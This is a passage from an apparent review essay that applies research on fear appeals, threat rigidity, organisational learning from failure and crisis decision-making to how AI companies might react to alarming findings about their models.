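Threat is less clearly good for groups with weak ties. In *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict*, Rempel and Fisher (1997) observed 31 groups of male college students in a simulated conflict over values and scarce resources. Groups that came to feel much more threatened got worse at solving problems, whether or not they had become more cohesive. But Rempel and Fisher measured how threatened the groups felt instead of assigning the threat at random, so some groups may have felt threatened because they were already doing badly.

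### Controlling the danger or the fear

The team experiments measured how well frightened people think. Health researchers have studied whether fear makes people protect themselves. They use fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger and recommend a way to avoid it.

Messages meant to frighten people can fail. *Appeal to fear in health care* reports that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified three defensive reactions in 1953. People avoided thinking about the subject, turned against the person warning them, or forgot, denied or played down the danger.

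Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to predict when people will react defensively and when they will act. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* describes its steps. People first judge how severe the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If they don't feel threatened, they do nothing. Otherwise, they consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

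People who believe they can avert a danger try to reduce it. A driver frightened by a film about texting puts his phone away, which makes him safer and less afraid. People who doubt they can avert the danger try to control their fear instead. Such a driver eases his fear, without reducing the danger, by deciding that he is skilled enough to text safely.

Stress researchers make a similar distinction. According to *Decisions Under Distress*, people are in a "challenge" state when a situation is demanding but they believe they can cope, and in a "threat" state when the demands seem greater than their resources. A challenge state motivates people to approach the problem, while a threat state motivates them to withdraw from it.

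Witte's model helps explain how an AI executive could be frightened and carry on as before. The attitude Paul Christiano described, "if I don't do this, someone else will", is a belief in low response efficacy. An executive who holds it may accept that the danger is real and that the company could stop, but think that stopping would achieve nothing because a rival would build the same system. Witte's model predicts that this executive will find a way to feel better, perhaps by deciding that the warnings are exaggerated. Frightening the executive further would not help much, but an enforceable limit on every developer might, because stopping would then reduce the danger.

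### Does fear without efficacy backfire?

Researchers disagree about how people respond to a frightening message when they see nothing useful to do about the threat. In the strong version of the theory, they behave worse than if they had never heard the message. In the weak version, the message has less effect, or none.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest test of whether frightening messages change attitudes, intentions and behaviour. It combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants and compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The average effect was *d* = 0.29, so the average person in the frightened groups scored higher than about 61% of those in the comparison groups. The effect was larger, at 0.43 across 92 samples, when the message also told people that they could take the recommended action or that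 it would work. That implies a small but positive effect of about 0.2 in the other samples. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, and no support for the idea that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones.

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did. Only six qualified. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy changed it only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71).

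There are only six of these experiments, but their design suits the question better than most. Many of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples measured only attitudes or intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 studies and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

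Individual experiments can support either side. In one experiment that Tannenbaum and colleagues included, on seeking help for bulimia, the effect of fear was −0.60 with low efficacy and 1.40 with high efficacy, but each comparison had only 22 people. In another, on tetanus vaccination, fear worked about equally well with an efficacy message (0.52) and without one (0.59). A much larger experiment from 1966, with more than 200 people in each comparison, found effects of 0.36, 0.52 and 1.71 as efficacy rose from low to medium to high, which fits the weak version well.

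The argument over fear appeals has continued. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* describes an emerging consensus against them, on the grounds that they work only in rare circumstances. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes an unresolved debate, in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals and the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

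The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Peters, Ruiter and Kok found that fear without efficacy had no effect on behaviour, rather than backfiring, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found a small benefit on a broader set of outcomes. These findings make it unlikely that an alarming internal memo at an AI company would make most employees more reckless, though it could easily change their views without affecting their behaviour.

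### Saying that an action works, and making it work

Efficacy matters, but how to produce it is less clear. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants and coded the two parts of efficacy separately. Fear appeals worked better when they said the recommended action would reduce the danger, but telling people they were capable of the action made no difference.

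This seems to conflict with an earlier meta-analysis by Paschal Sheeran and colleagues, which Bigsby and Albarracín summarise. It found an effect of 0.38 for interventions that raised only people's belief that the action would work, and 0.98 for those that also raised their belief that they could do it. But Sheeran and colleagues selected interventions that had changed people's beliefs, while Bigsby and Albarracín coded what the messages said. Both results make sense if reassurance often fails to convince people. An AI company that tells its researchers they are free to halt a training run is sending a self-efficacy message, but the researchers have better reason to believe it if they have seen a colleague halt one and keep their job.

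Research on computer security is closer to working conditions inside a company. In *Examining the Differential Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Information Security Management*, Lowry, Moody and colleagues (2023) combined 383 studies to test which beliefs and feelings predict whether people want to protect information. People's belief that they could protect it effectively was a stronger predictor than their belief that it was under threat. Feeling afraid was also a stronger predictor than believing there was a threat.

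Lowry and colleagues also examined what people gain from behaving unsafely, such as time saved by ignoring a security rule. These rewards strongly reduced people's motivation to protect themselves and increased their motivation to be defensive. At an AI company, the rewards for unsafe behavior include revenue, prestige and a lead over rivals, which are far larger than the few minutes an employee saves by reusing a password.

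Warnings alone do little to offset rewards like these. *When information security depends on font size*, an experiment with nearly 1,500 participants, varied how threatening and how noticeable a security warning was. The differences in fear and in the intention to take precautions were statistically reliable but small (*f* = 0.16 and 0.15). The choice of warning explained only 2% to 3% of the variation between people.

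### From an hour's task to months of alarm

The groups studied by Turner and colleagues finished their task in about half an hour, but an AI company may be alarmed for months. This gives its leaders time to calm down, hire specialists and consult outsiders, which a student in a laboratory can't do. It also gives them time to become exhausted and to make emergency arrangements permanent. None of these team experiments lasted long enough to show whether the extra time does more good than harm.

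Even during a long period of alarm, people make many decisions quickly. If five executives have an hour to decide whether to stop a training run, they could easily settle on an answer before examining every option, as Keinan's students did. The experiments are a better guide to such a meeting than to how a company changes over six months.

Experienced executives might resist the pressure better than students. *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (Tait, 1986) used questionnaire replies from executives at 263 manufacturing companies that had recently opened or expanded plants, or planned to. It tested a theory that people handle information most carefully under moderate stress, and less carefully when stress is low or high. Only one of four measures, the number of alternatives the executives considered, fit this pattern, and only weakly. But the executives were describing their own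 decisions and may have missed their mistakes, as Turner and colleagues' students did. Opening a factory is also probably less frightening than losing control of an AI model.

These laboratory experiments also can't test whether threat pushes an organisation back to its old habits, because three students who have just met have no dominant response as a team. The imaginary companies Halt and Launch differed only in those habits. Kamphuis maintains that actions based on well-learned rules hold up under threat, while complex problem-solving suffers. If so, a developer should practise stopping a model until doing so is routine, and should have people outside the emergency help with the parts that need fresh thinking.

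The research on frightening messages has different gaps. The average participant in Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples was about 23 years old, and most of the studies measured results on the same day as the message. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured whether the message had frightened anyone. Frightening messages worked better for actions people take once, such as getting vaccinated, than for those they must repeat, such as exercising. By analogy, fear might get a company to cancel one training run but be a poor way to keep its staff reading monitoring logs every day for a year.

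AI companies could run better experiments on their own teams, which are permanent and have real habits. A company could choose half of its teams at random to practise stopping a model and passing on warnings. Months later, it could hold a surprise drill for all the teams and count the warnings each one missed.

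## Field studies of companies facing danger or recovering from failure

Researchers who follow companies through years of threat can see whether spending, authority and working methods change. But they cannot randomly assign threats to companies, so it is harder to tell what caused the changes.

### Newspapers that spent more and changed little

Clark Gilbert's 2005 study shows how a threatened company can overhaul its budget without changing its habits. Gilbert studied eight newspapers, owned by four companies, as the internet began to threaten their business. He conducted 62 interviews, read internal documents and observed meetings.

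Gilbert divided inertia, which researchers had usually treated as one thing, into resource rigidity and routine rigidity. Resource rigidity is a failure to move money, staff and management time to a new problem. Routine rigidity is a failure to change how people work, even after the money and staff have moved.

Fear overcame the newspapers' resource rigidity. When managers at the eight newspapers came to see the internet as a threat, they raised spending on it by up to 400%. In *Change in the presence of residual fit*, a companion study of a single newspaper organisation, Gilbert (2006) says that companies typically do little about an opportunity like this until they see it as a threat.

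The same fear made the newspapers' routines more rigid. Headquarters took over decisions, managers cut back on experiments, and staff copied the methods of the printed paper. A newspaper can spend heavily on the internet and learn very little about it if it puts its print articles on a website and sends its usual sales staff to sell the usual advertisements.

The threat-rigidity model predicts the tighter control and the return to old methods. It also predicts cost-cutting, but these newspapers spent more. One likely reason they tightened control while spending more is that a large emergency budget attracts senior people's attention. They don't want junior staff to take risks with the money, and a failed experiment is harder to defend when the whole company is watching.

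An AI company could easily do the same. After a frightening incident, it might give its safety team five times as many staff and chips but still have the team run the same tests in the same two weeks before each release. Anyone who judged the company by its safety budget would overestimate how much it had changed.

### Why separate units helped

Routines became less rigid when a newspaper ran its online business as a separate unit. The parent company's executives could still see the internet as a threat, and so keep funding the unit, while people inside it saw an opportunity and tried new things. Gilbert's companion study also found that the two views could coexist within one organisation.

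This remedy may not work for AI safety. A newspaper's online unit could succeed by building its own product and ignoring the printed paper, but a safety team succeeds only if it changes what the rest of the company trains and releases. A separate office might help the team invent better tests, yet whoever decides on releases could still ignore the results. Separation makes more sense for work that can stand alone, such as building new monitoring tools.

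### Bookshops, mobile phones and a sense of control

FORRT's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat Gilbert's 2005 study and records the outcome as "mixed". König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021) made that attempt in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*. They followed companies in book retailing and telecommunications over long periods and found "important anomalies" in Gilbert's account.

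Gilbert had argued that seeing a change as a threat was both necessary and sufficient to free resources. Evidence from German booksellers and European mobile phone companies didn't fit this claim. *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest of the replication by the business school ESCP, explains the mismatch by noting that a single scale from threat to opportunity mixes up whether managers expect a gain or a loss with how much control they think they have.

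Threat was neither sufficient nor necessary for managers to free up resources. Those who expected a loss did so only when they felt a medium amount of control, and those who expected a substantial gain did so as long as they felt in control.

The result for losses makes sense because a manager who feels helpless has no reason to spend money on a problem, and one who feels fully in control may see no need to. The helpless manager resembles the people in Kim Witte's model who control their fear instead of the danger. An AI executive who feels in control because they completely trust the company's monitoring software might turn down a request for more safety staff, even while believing that a model could do terrible harm.

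However, "medium" is vague enough that researchers who see a company spend more could decide afterwards that its managers must have felt a medium amount of control. König and colleagues also separated control from gain and loss in response to anomalies they had already found, so their version needs to be tested on companies they didn't use to develop it.

Both studies present separate units as the remedy but give slightly different reasons why they work. According to ESCP, a separate venture develops its own identity and a feeling of freedom. Its staff then expect to gain and feel in control, which encourages them to experiment.

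An AI developer might pay for better safety research without being afraid, because it expects hospitals and banks to prefer a more reliable model. If fear makes headquarters take over and cut experiments, spending for this reason might avoid both effects.

### The carburettor makers' last gasp

Furr and Snow (2012), in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, dispute the usual view that threatened companies cling to a doomed product. They studied the entire carburettor industry over 20 years. Carburettors mix fuel with air for a car's engine, and electronic fuel injection was threatening to replace them. In response, makers moved resources around and combined technologies in new ways, and carburettor performance improved in an unexpected burst that Furr and Snow call a "last gasp".

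Some of the makers built hybrids that drew on both technologies. *Intergenerational Hybrids* (Furr and Snow, 2015) found that these companies used what they learned from the new technology to improve the old one. Building better hybrids helped them make better products when they moved to the new technology.

INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes later research on how the industry responded to fuel injection between 1978 and 1992. Some manufacturers improved their carburettors, which delayed the switch and helped many of them survive.

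Part of an old technology's last gasp may be an illusion. The management scholar Rita McGrath describes Snow's finding that an old technology can appear to improve because it is no longer used where it performs worst. Suppose carburettors give 20 miles per gallon in heavy cars and 30 in light ones, and carmakers build equal numbers of each, so the average is 25. If the makers of heavy cars switch to fuel injection, the average for carburettors rises to 30, even though the carburettors themselves are unchanged.

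The study is still good evidence that threatened companies can be inventive, but it is weaker evidence against threat rigidity than its title suggests. A carburettor maker that works harder on carburettors is doing what it has always done, so the improvement could be a dominant response. The hybrids are harder to explain as a dominant response because the companies had to learn an unfamiliar technology to build them.

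Furr and Snow point out that a last gasp can also give a company false hope. An AI developer might add filters and monitors to a kind of model it doesn't know how to make safe, see its test scores improve, and decide to keep building bigger versions.

### Do organisations learn from failed launches?

The newspapers and carburettor makers feared losing business to new technologies. An AI company that fears its own model can learn more from research on whether organisations become safer after an accident.

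Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied rocket launches, where success and failure are easy to tell apart. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* summarises their 2010 paper, *Failing to Learn?*, which covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures. They used logistic regression, a statistical model of the odds that something will happen, to relate the result of each launch to the organisation's record. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again.

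Lessons from failure also seemed to last longer than lessons from success. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, organisations still had 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If knowledge kept fading at those rates, half of what an organisation learned from a failure would be gone in about six years, compared with about eight months for a success.

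Madsen and Desai's main example is NASA. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch. The foam damaged a booster rocket, but the mission went ahead and NASA did little to investigate. Columbia also lost a piece of foam when it launched in January 2003, and the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. Investigators went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. In *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010), Desai says the responses differed because people classified the Atlantis flight as a success.

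The Atlantis incident was a warning shot, an event that shows a danger is real without causing a catastrophe. Madsen and Desai found that organisations are bad at learning from near misses and small failures. This is discouraging for AI, because people who fear a catastrophe hope developers will learn enough from smaller incidents to avoid one.

### A flaw in the evidence for learning

The statistics behind these findings may be misleading. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, list Madsen and Desai's paper among several that use running totals of past successes and failures to predict whether the next attempt will fail. They tested this method by simulating sets of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results. The method regularly produced strong evidence of learning, even though no learning was possible in these data. In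 one set with six failures, each past failure seemed to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points.

This happens because, among attempts with the same number of earlier failures, any failure comes last. For example, the attempts with exactly two earlier failures form a run of successes that ends with the third failure. The count of successes is highest at that point, so the calculation links more successes with a higher risk of failure. But the true risk never rises, so the calculation has to offset this apparent increase. It can do so only through the count of past failures, so each failure appears to have made the next attempt safer.

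Running totals also make the usual test of statistical significance unreliable. In the random data, results that should have appeared 5% of the time appeared in about half of the trials.

Bennett and Snyder then applied the method to American liver transplants, counting a death within a day as a failure. The method seemed to show that transplant centres learned from these deaths, but it showed about twice as much "learning" when the researchers replaced the real deaths with random ones.

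The study's preferred test uses only recent failures. Among nearly 112,000 transplants between 1989 and 2011, about 1.1% of patients died within a day. If the previous patient at the same centre had died that quickly, the next patient's risk was about 0.7 percentage points higher, though the estimate is very uncertain. Earlier deaths made no clear difference.

One weakness of this test is that the next transplant came an average of nine days later, which may be too soon for a hospital to finish an inquiry and change its methods. NASA stopped flying shuttles after Columbia and had much longer to learn. The records also didn't identify the surgeons, so a surgeon who learned from a death could have been off duty for the next operation.

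Bennett and Snyder don't rule out that organisations learn from failure, and they accept that details of the earlier studies may have reduced the problem. For example, Madsen and Desai's model gave less weight to older experience, which may help with the significance test. Madsen and Desai's main finding could still be right, but the figures of 89% and 34% are too doubtful to use in planning.

Rocket launches may also be unusually easy to learn from. Schulze, Barlow and Angus note in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that the statistical evidence comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. They consider it an open question what happens when failures are common and hard to explain. A lot of AI research fits that description, since developers often can't say why a model misbehaved.

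### How long caution lasts

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) examines how companies respond to a serious error and whether that response lasts. It develops a theory from NASA's Challenger accident in 1986 and Columbia accident in 2003, then tests it on every drug company that introduced an approved drug in the United States between 1997 and 2004.

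UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of 146 companies had a serious drug error over an eight-year period. Such errors can lead a company to withdraw a drug for safety reasons, or lead regulators to reject a new drug or require a prominent warning on its label. After an error, the companies did more drug testing, published more articles connected to new clinical trials and applied for significantly fewer patents. They then became less cautious again, other priorities returned, and more errors followed.

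The problem with running totals shouldn't affect the rise and fall in caution, because Haunschild and colleagues measured caution by research activity, not by whether the companies failed again.

Caution can fade when people who remember the error leave, new executives arrive and investors grow impatient. Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* adds Francisco Polidoro's explanations that journalists and the public lose interest, and that early success in preventing a repeat gives a company a false sense of security. Microsoft, a case closer to AI, has had to overhaul its security more than once.

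Polidoro told UT Austin News that no company in the sample supported the idea that a company can do equally well at safety and a competing goal. If that holds for AI, a developer's promise to become much safer without slowing down deserves suspicion.

But a company may test less for reasons other than forgetting. If it ran extra trials to find out whether a drug damages the liver, it can reasonably stop once it knows the answer. Regulators may also have demanded some of the trials, and the fall in patents could partly reflect money lost on the withdrawn drug. Patents, trials and articles show where a company put its effort, but they don't measure how safe its drugs were.

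Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, turned the theory into a computer simulation. Attention to safety jumps after a serious error, then fades. The organisation's knowledge slowly rises or falls towards the level of attention, and another error becomes more likely as knowledge shrinks. Simulated companies with a strong emphasis on safety had fewer errors but built up less knowledge from failure. The simulation uses no new data, so it can show that the theory is internally consistent but not that real companies behave this way.

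The months after a scare may be the best time for an AI company to make commitments that are hard to drop later. It could sign a multi-year contract with outside evaluators, or give safety staff a fixed share of computing power. Once people stopped worrying, they would have to cancel these commitments openly rather than just let them lapse.

### What cases and large samples can miss

The findings of a case study can depend heavily on when it begins and ends. A researcher who visits a company soon after an accident sees it at its most cautious, while one who visits years later may see something like NASA's weak response to the foam that fell from Atlantis.

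Case studies have a great advantage here because they can record what managers thought. Gilbert could ask whether people saw the internet as a threat and watch how they made decisions. Madsen and Desai counted launches, and Haunschild and colleagues counted trials and patents. Neither study measured fear, so their results are about failure, which may or may not frighten the people responsible.

Gilbert's sample is small, however. Newspapers with the same owner share a headquarters, so for the question of who took over decisions, his eight newspapers are closer to four independent cases. An interviewer who already suspects that fear causes rigidity may also be more likely to find it.

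Larger samples aren't necessarily more reliable. Bennett and Snyder's paper won a prize in 2026 from *Strategy Science*, the journal that published it. In the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, the judges say that qualitative studies, which mostly find that organisations seldom learn from failure, are more informative on this subject unless researchers fix the statistical flaw. This is a fair criticism of one method, but case studies still have their own weaknesses.

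The same problem affects strategic management research more broadly. *Scientific apophenia in strategic management research* examined 300 papers from leading outlets and estimated that 24% to 40% of their statistically significant results would lose significance if someone repeated the studies. In about half of those cases, the true effect was probably close to zero.

Both kinds of study can also miss companies that no longer exist. Suppose 100 companies skip safety tests, 20 of them go bankrupt after an accident, and the other 80 grow quickly. A researcher who looks only at survivors will find that every company that skipped tests grew quickly. Furr and Snow reduced this problem by studying the whole carburettor industry.

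Chance can also look like learning. A company that has an unusually bad year will probably have a more ordinary one next, even if its managers' changes have no effect, and the managers will be tempted to credit those changes.

The hardest possibility to rule out is that something else caused both the threat and the response. A new chief executive might talk constantly about danger and also like to make every decision personally. At the newspapers Gilbert studied, the spending itself could have been the cause, since headquarters might take control of any project whose budget had grown fivefold, whether or not executives were frightened. One way to check is to look at companies that invest heavily because they expect a gain. If their headquarters also take over and cut experiments, fear did not make the newspapers rigid.

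## How governments decided in international crises

A government that faces a possible war may have to decide within days, in secret, and with little chance of undoing a mistake. An AI company could be in much the same position if it found something alarming in one of its models. Many governments' minutes, telegrams and diaries are now public, so researchers can check who took part, which options they discussed and who objected.

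### What counts as a crisis

In a 1963 paper that Boin reprinted in *Crisis Management* (2008), the political scientist Charles Hermann defined a crisis as an event that threatens an organisation's most important values, leaves little time to respond and comes as a surprise. Hermann used "surprise" to mean that nobody had recognised the event was possible, which is worse than having no plan for it.

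Hermann expected organisations in a crisis to collect and pass on information through fewer channels, and to leave decisions to fewer or more senior people. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton built similar ideas into their theory of threat rigidity 18 years later. Hermann also thought the remaining channels might become overloaded.

One of his examples was the American U-2 spy plane the Soviet Union shot down in 1960. A small group met President Dwight Eisenhower and agreed to use a prepared cover story and have the State Department issue all statements. A small group can decide quickly, but it may not inform everyone who needs to know. In this case, the White House press secretary learned of the decision too late and announced that NASA would issue bulletins as well.

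Hermann called such cases illustrations, not conclusive evidence. He had slightly firmer support from Dean Pruitt's research at the State Department. Officials there consulted fewer people when they were short of time, and more dangerous problems needed approval from a higher-ranking official.

Hermann (1969) later argued in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* that the effect of a serious threat depends on how much warning and time people have.

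| Warning | Time to decide | Expected response | Example from American policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Short | A few top officials decide, with little new information | Korea, 1950; Cuba, 1962 |
| Surprise | Long | Officials search widely and consider new ideas | Britain's sudden end to aid for Greece, 1947 |
| Expected | Short | Officials carry out a prepared plan almost automatically | Berlin blockade, 1948 |
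| Expected | Long | Departments bargain over rival proposals | Communist victory in China, 1949 |

In Berlin, American officials had watched Soviet restrictions on traffic grow since January 1948, and General Lucius Clay had proposed an airlift by early April. The Soviets started blocking traffic on June 24, and Clay asked for flights to begin within a day.

Much of the alarm at AI companies in 2026 built up over months, so Hermann's scheme would predict arguments between departments more than executives suddenly taking control. If a model began attacking another company's computers overnight, that would be closer to a true crisis, unless its developer had already planned for it.

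### Turning documents into data

People act on the situation they think they are in, so Hermann wanted to measure how threatening, urgent and surprising the situation seemed to them. The best way is to interview them. Without interviews, researchers rely on public statements, memoirs, and accounts by colleagues and journalists.

Coders read this material with a fixed list of questions and record what they find. Esser and a colleague, Lindoerfer, searched the official report on NASA's Challenger accident for signs of groupthink, as Esser recounts in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998). They scored 88 statements, and twice as many pointed towards groupthink as away from it. The proportion pointing towards groupthink rose in the last 24 hours before launch.

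Aldag and Fuller (1993) argue in *Beyond Fiasco* that this rise may show only that the group was converging on a decision. Esser and Lindoerfer also admitted that they had no comparison group. More seriously, anyone who codes a famous disaster knows how it ended, and people who know a decision ended badly tend to assume the process was bad too.

### Europe in 1914

Hermann's 1963 paper cites a study by Zinnes, North and Koch of diplomatic documents from the weeks before the First World War. At first, the governments of Germany and Austria-Hungary strongly wanted to avoid war until their forces were in a better position. As the leaders' language became more emotional, which Hermann treats as a sign of stress, they gave up that aim.

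Ole Holsti, who also studied the 1914 documents, found that leaders under greater stress worried more about running out of time. They came to see their own options as shrinking but believed that their enemies still had several. Each side could therefore think that only the other could prevent a war.

Paul Christiano described a similar attitude among AI developers: "if I don't do this, someone else will". But a minister who writes that his country has no choice may believe it or may be preparing an excuse, and so may a chief executive who makes the same claim.

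Once the fighting began, General Joseph Joffre and the French General Staff held rigidly to a planned offensive. They disregarded field commanders' warnings that the Germans might surround the French army. This fits threat rigidity well.

### Janis's theory of groupthink

Irving Janis, who had earlier studied how people react to frightening health messages, wanted to know why able advisers endorse terrible plans. His answer was groupthink, in which members of a close group want so much to agree that they stop judging the alternatives realistically. Janis warned in *Group think* that the danger grows with a group's "amiability and esprit de corps".

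He developed the theory from four American failures: the lack of preparation for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted these with two decisions he admired, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up as another example of groupthink.

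According to Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, groupthink becomes more likely when a cohesive group is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a preferred answer, it has no methodical way of deciding, and its members have similar backgrounds. Stress from an outside threat also raises the risk, as do recent failures that have shaken the members' confidence. Aldag and Fuller specify that the stress matters when members have little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's.

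Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement and put pressure on dissenters. Some act as "mindguards", shielding the group from unwelcome information. The group then considers too few options, overlooks risks and makes no plan for failure.

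He also proposed nine safeguards, six of which a group can adopt without involving anyone new:

- The leader holds back any preference at first.
- Every member acts as a critic.
- Someone argues against the plan at each meeting.
- Subgroups examine the proposals separately.
- The group spends extra time on a rival's warning signals and possible intentions.
- It meets again to reconsider before announcing its decision.

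The other three bring in more people. Members discuss the problem with trusted associates, outside experts challenge the group, and separate groups with their own leaders work on the same question.

An AI company that fears theft may hesitate to do anything that lets more people learn a secret. But the need for secrecy is no reason for an executive to start a meeting by announcing the answer.

### How groupthink fared in later tests

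In 1998, Esser listed 10 historical cases in which researchers had confirmed groupthink and five in which they had found careful decision-making. He considered a 1992 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues the most rigorous. It used a Q sort, in which raters arrange statements about a group by how well they describe it. The researchers used published histories to do this for 10 decisions, then compared the results with ideal patterns of groupthink and of careful decision-making. The comparison supported Janis's verdicts on all seven of his own cases.

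Tetlock and colleagues found less support for his explanation. Faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to a push for agreement, but cohesion and a stressful situation were not.

A 1989 study by Clark McCauley also found that neither cohesion nor outside threat helped predict groupthink. But Aldag and Fuller point out that all eight decisions McCauley examined involved a cohesive group under high threat. Without groups under low threat for comparison, the study can't show what difference fear makes.

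Researchers sometimes disagree about whether groupthink occurred. One found all eight symptoms of groupthink in President Jimmy Carter's decision to try to rescue American hostages in Iran. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that the same decision did not fit the groupthink pattern.

Rose reviewed more than 60 articles and found no agreement on whether groupthink theory is valid. All 17 case studies in his review reported evidence of groupthink, perhaps partly because researchers tended to choose decisions that went wrong. The most ambitious laboratory test of the theory confirmed only two of 23 predictions.

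The theory's best-supported claim is that groups usually discuss fewer alternatives when their leaders push a preferred answer, although Aldag and Fuller object that this is true almost by definition. Even so, an AI company has better evidence for changing how its executives run meetings than for worrying about how well its team members get on.

### Do better procedures lead to better outcomes?

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, checked presidential decisions in 19 crises since the Second World War for seven defects, such as failing to examine risks or to consider enough alternatives. Outside experts rated how each crisis affected American interests and international conflict. When decisions had more defects, the crisis tended to turn out worse for American interests and to increase conflict.

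In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) criticized the study using its best-documented case, the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that new evidence had shown Herek and colleagues' sources to be incomplete, and he disputed their conclusions and criteria. They defended their assessment in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1989), accusing Welch of "major errors" in the subtitle.

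Correcting one of the 19 cases would probably not remove the overall pattern. But if the coders misjudged the crisis with the best records, they may have misjudged some of the other 18 too.

The correlation could also arise because an easy crisis allows both a careful discussion and a good result. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, tested this with 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, using ratings from 21 foreign-policy experts. The situation made very little difference to the outcome or to how well the group handled information, but the group's structure and its handling of information were both related to the outcome.

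*Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) followed up the research on the 19 crises by looking for the causes of errors in handling information. Its five warning signs included having no tradition of impartial leadership and no tradition of methodical procedures.

These findings suggest that once a government is in serious trouble, how its leaders run the discussion matters more than how serious the trouble is. The studies mostly compare tense decisions with other tense decisions, so they don't show that fear is harmless. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises*, by Keller, Yang and James, attributes the shortage of rigorous tests to a lack of data and proposes adding information on decision-making to existing large sets of cases.

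### Does power always move to the top?

In 1993, 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin challenged the common belief that crises centralise decisions. They accepted that power often moves to a few executives, that national governments take over from local ones, and that people look for a strong leader while parliaments step back. But much of the evidence came from international crises in which researchers had concentrated on presidents, monarchs and their closest advisers. Looking at other kinds of crisis, and at the people closer to events, they found seven other patterns:

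- Informal decentralisation: people close to the problem gain control without a formal change in the rules. After an explosion on Apollo 13, ground controllers gradually gave the astronauts a larger part in bringing the spacecraft home.
- Formal decentralisation: leaders hand over authority in advance. American presidents authorised some military commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack if an enemy disabled Washington.
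- Bureaucratic politics: agencies compete with one another. Rivalry between the armed services damaged the planning of the Iran hostage rescue.
- Non-decision: leaders overlook a choice, leave it to others or decide not to act.
- Paralysis: leaders are too overwhelmed to respond. In the mid-1960s, the mayor of Amsterdam ignored increasingly urgent notes that a mob was turning on a newspaper.
- Situational dominance: events force people on the spot to improvise. East German guards opened the Berlin Wall in 1989 under pressure from the crowd.
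- Strategic evasion: leaders insist that the problem belongs to someone else, for example by treating an industrial dispute as a matter for the police.

Strict central control can cause paralysis. At a football match in Brussels in 1985, British fans attacked Italian fans and set off a panic in which 39 people died. Junior police officers had watched the danger grow for 25 minutes, but they had no specific orders, couldn't reach their commander, and weren't allowed to contact anyone higher up. An AI engineer who sees a model misbehaving could be similarly stuck if only an absent manager can approve a shutdown.

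't Hart and colleagues suggest that an organisation's response to a crisis depends partly on how much time it has and how it normally works. When a strict hierarchy is short of time, they expect its leaders to take more control and its front-line staff to freeze. In a more flexible organisation, they expect that leaders are more likely to share or evade decisions, and front-line staff are more likely to act on their own. With more time, they expect rivalry between departments to increase.

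These are hypotheses. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate variety, so the cases can't show how common each pattern is, but they do show that centralisation isn't inevitable. They may also explain why laboratory teams under threat sometimes centralised and sometimes didn't.

### The Cuban missile crisis

On October 16, 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He gathered a small group of advisers, later known as ExCom, who met in secret for six days before he announced a naval blockade on television. Many of these advisers had approved the Bay of Pigs invasion 18 months earlier.

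This time Kennedy made disagreement easier. He stayed away from some meetings so people would speak more freely, and the advisers split into subgroups to develop rival plans. His brother Robert and his aide Theodore Sorensen had the job of questioning everyone's assumptions. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara even doubted that the missiles changed much, since a missile could hit the United States from Moscow as well as from Cuba.

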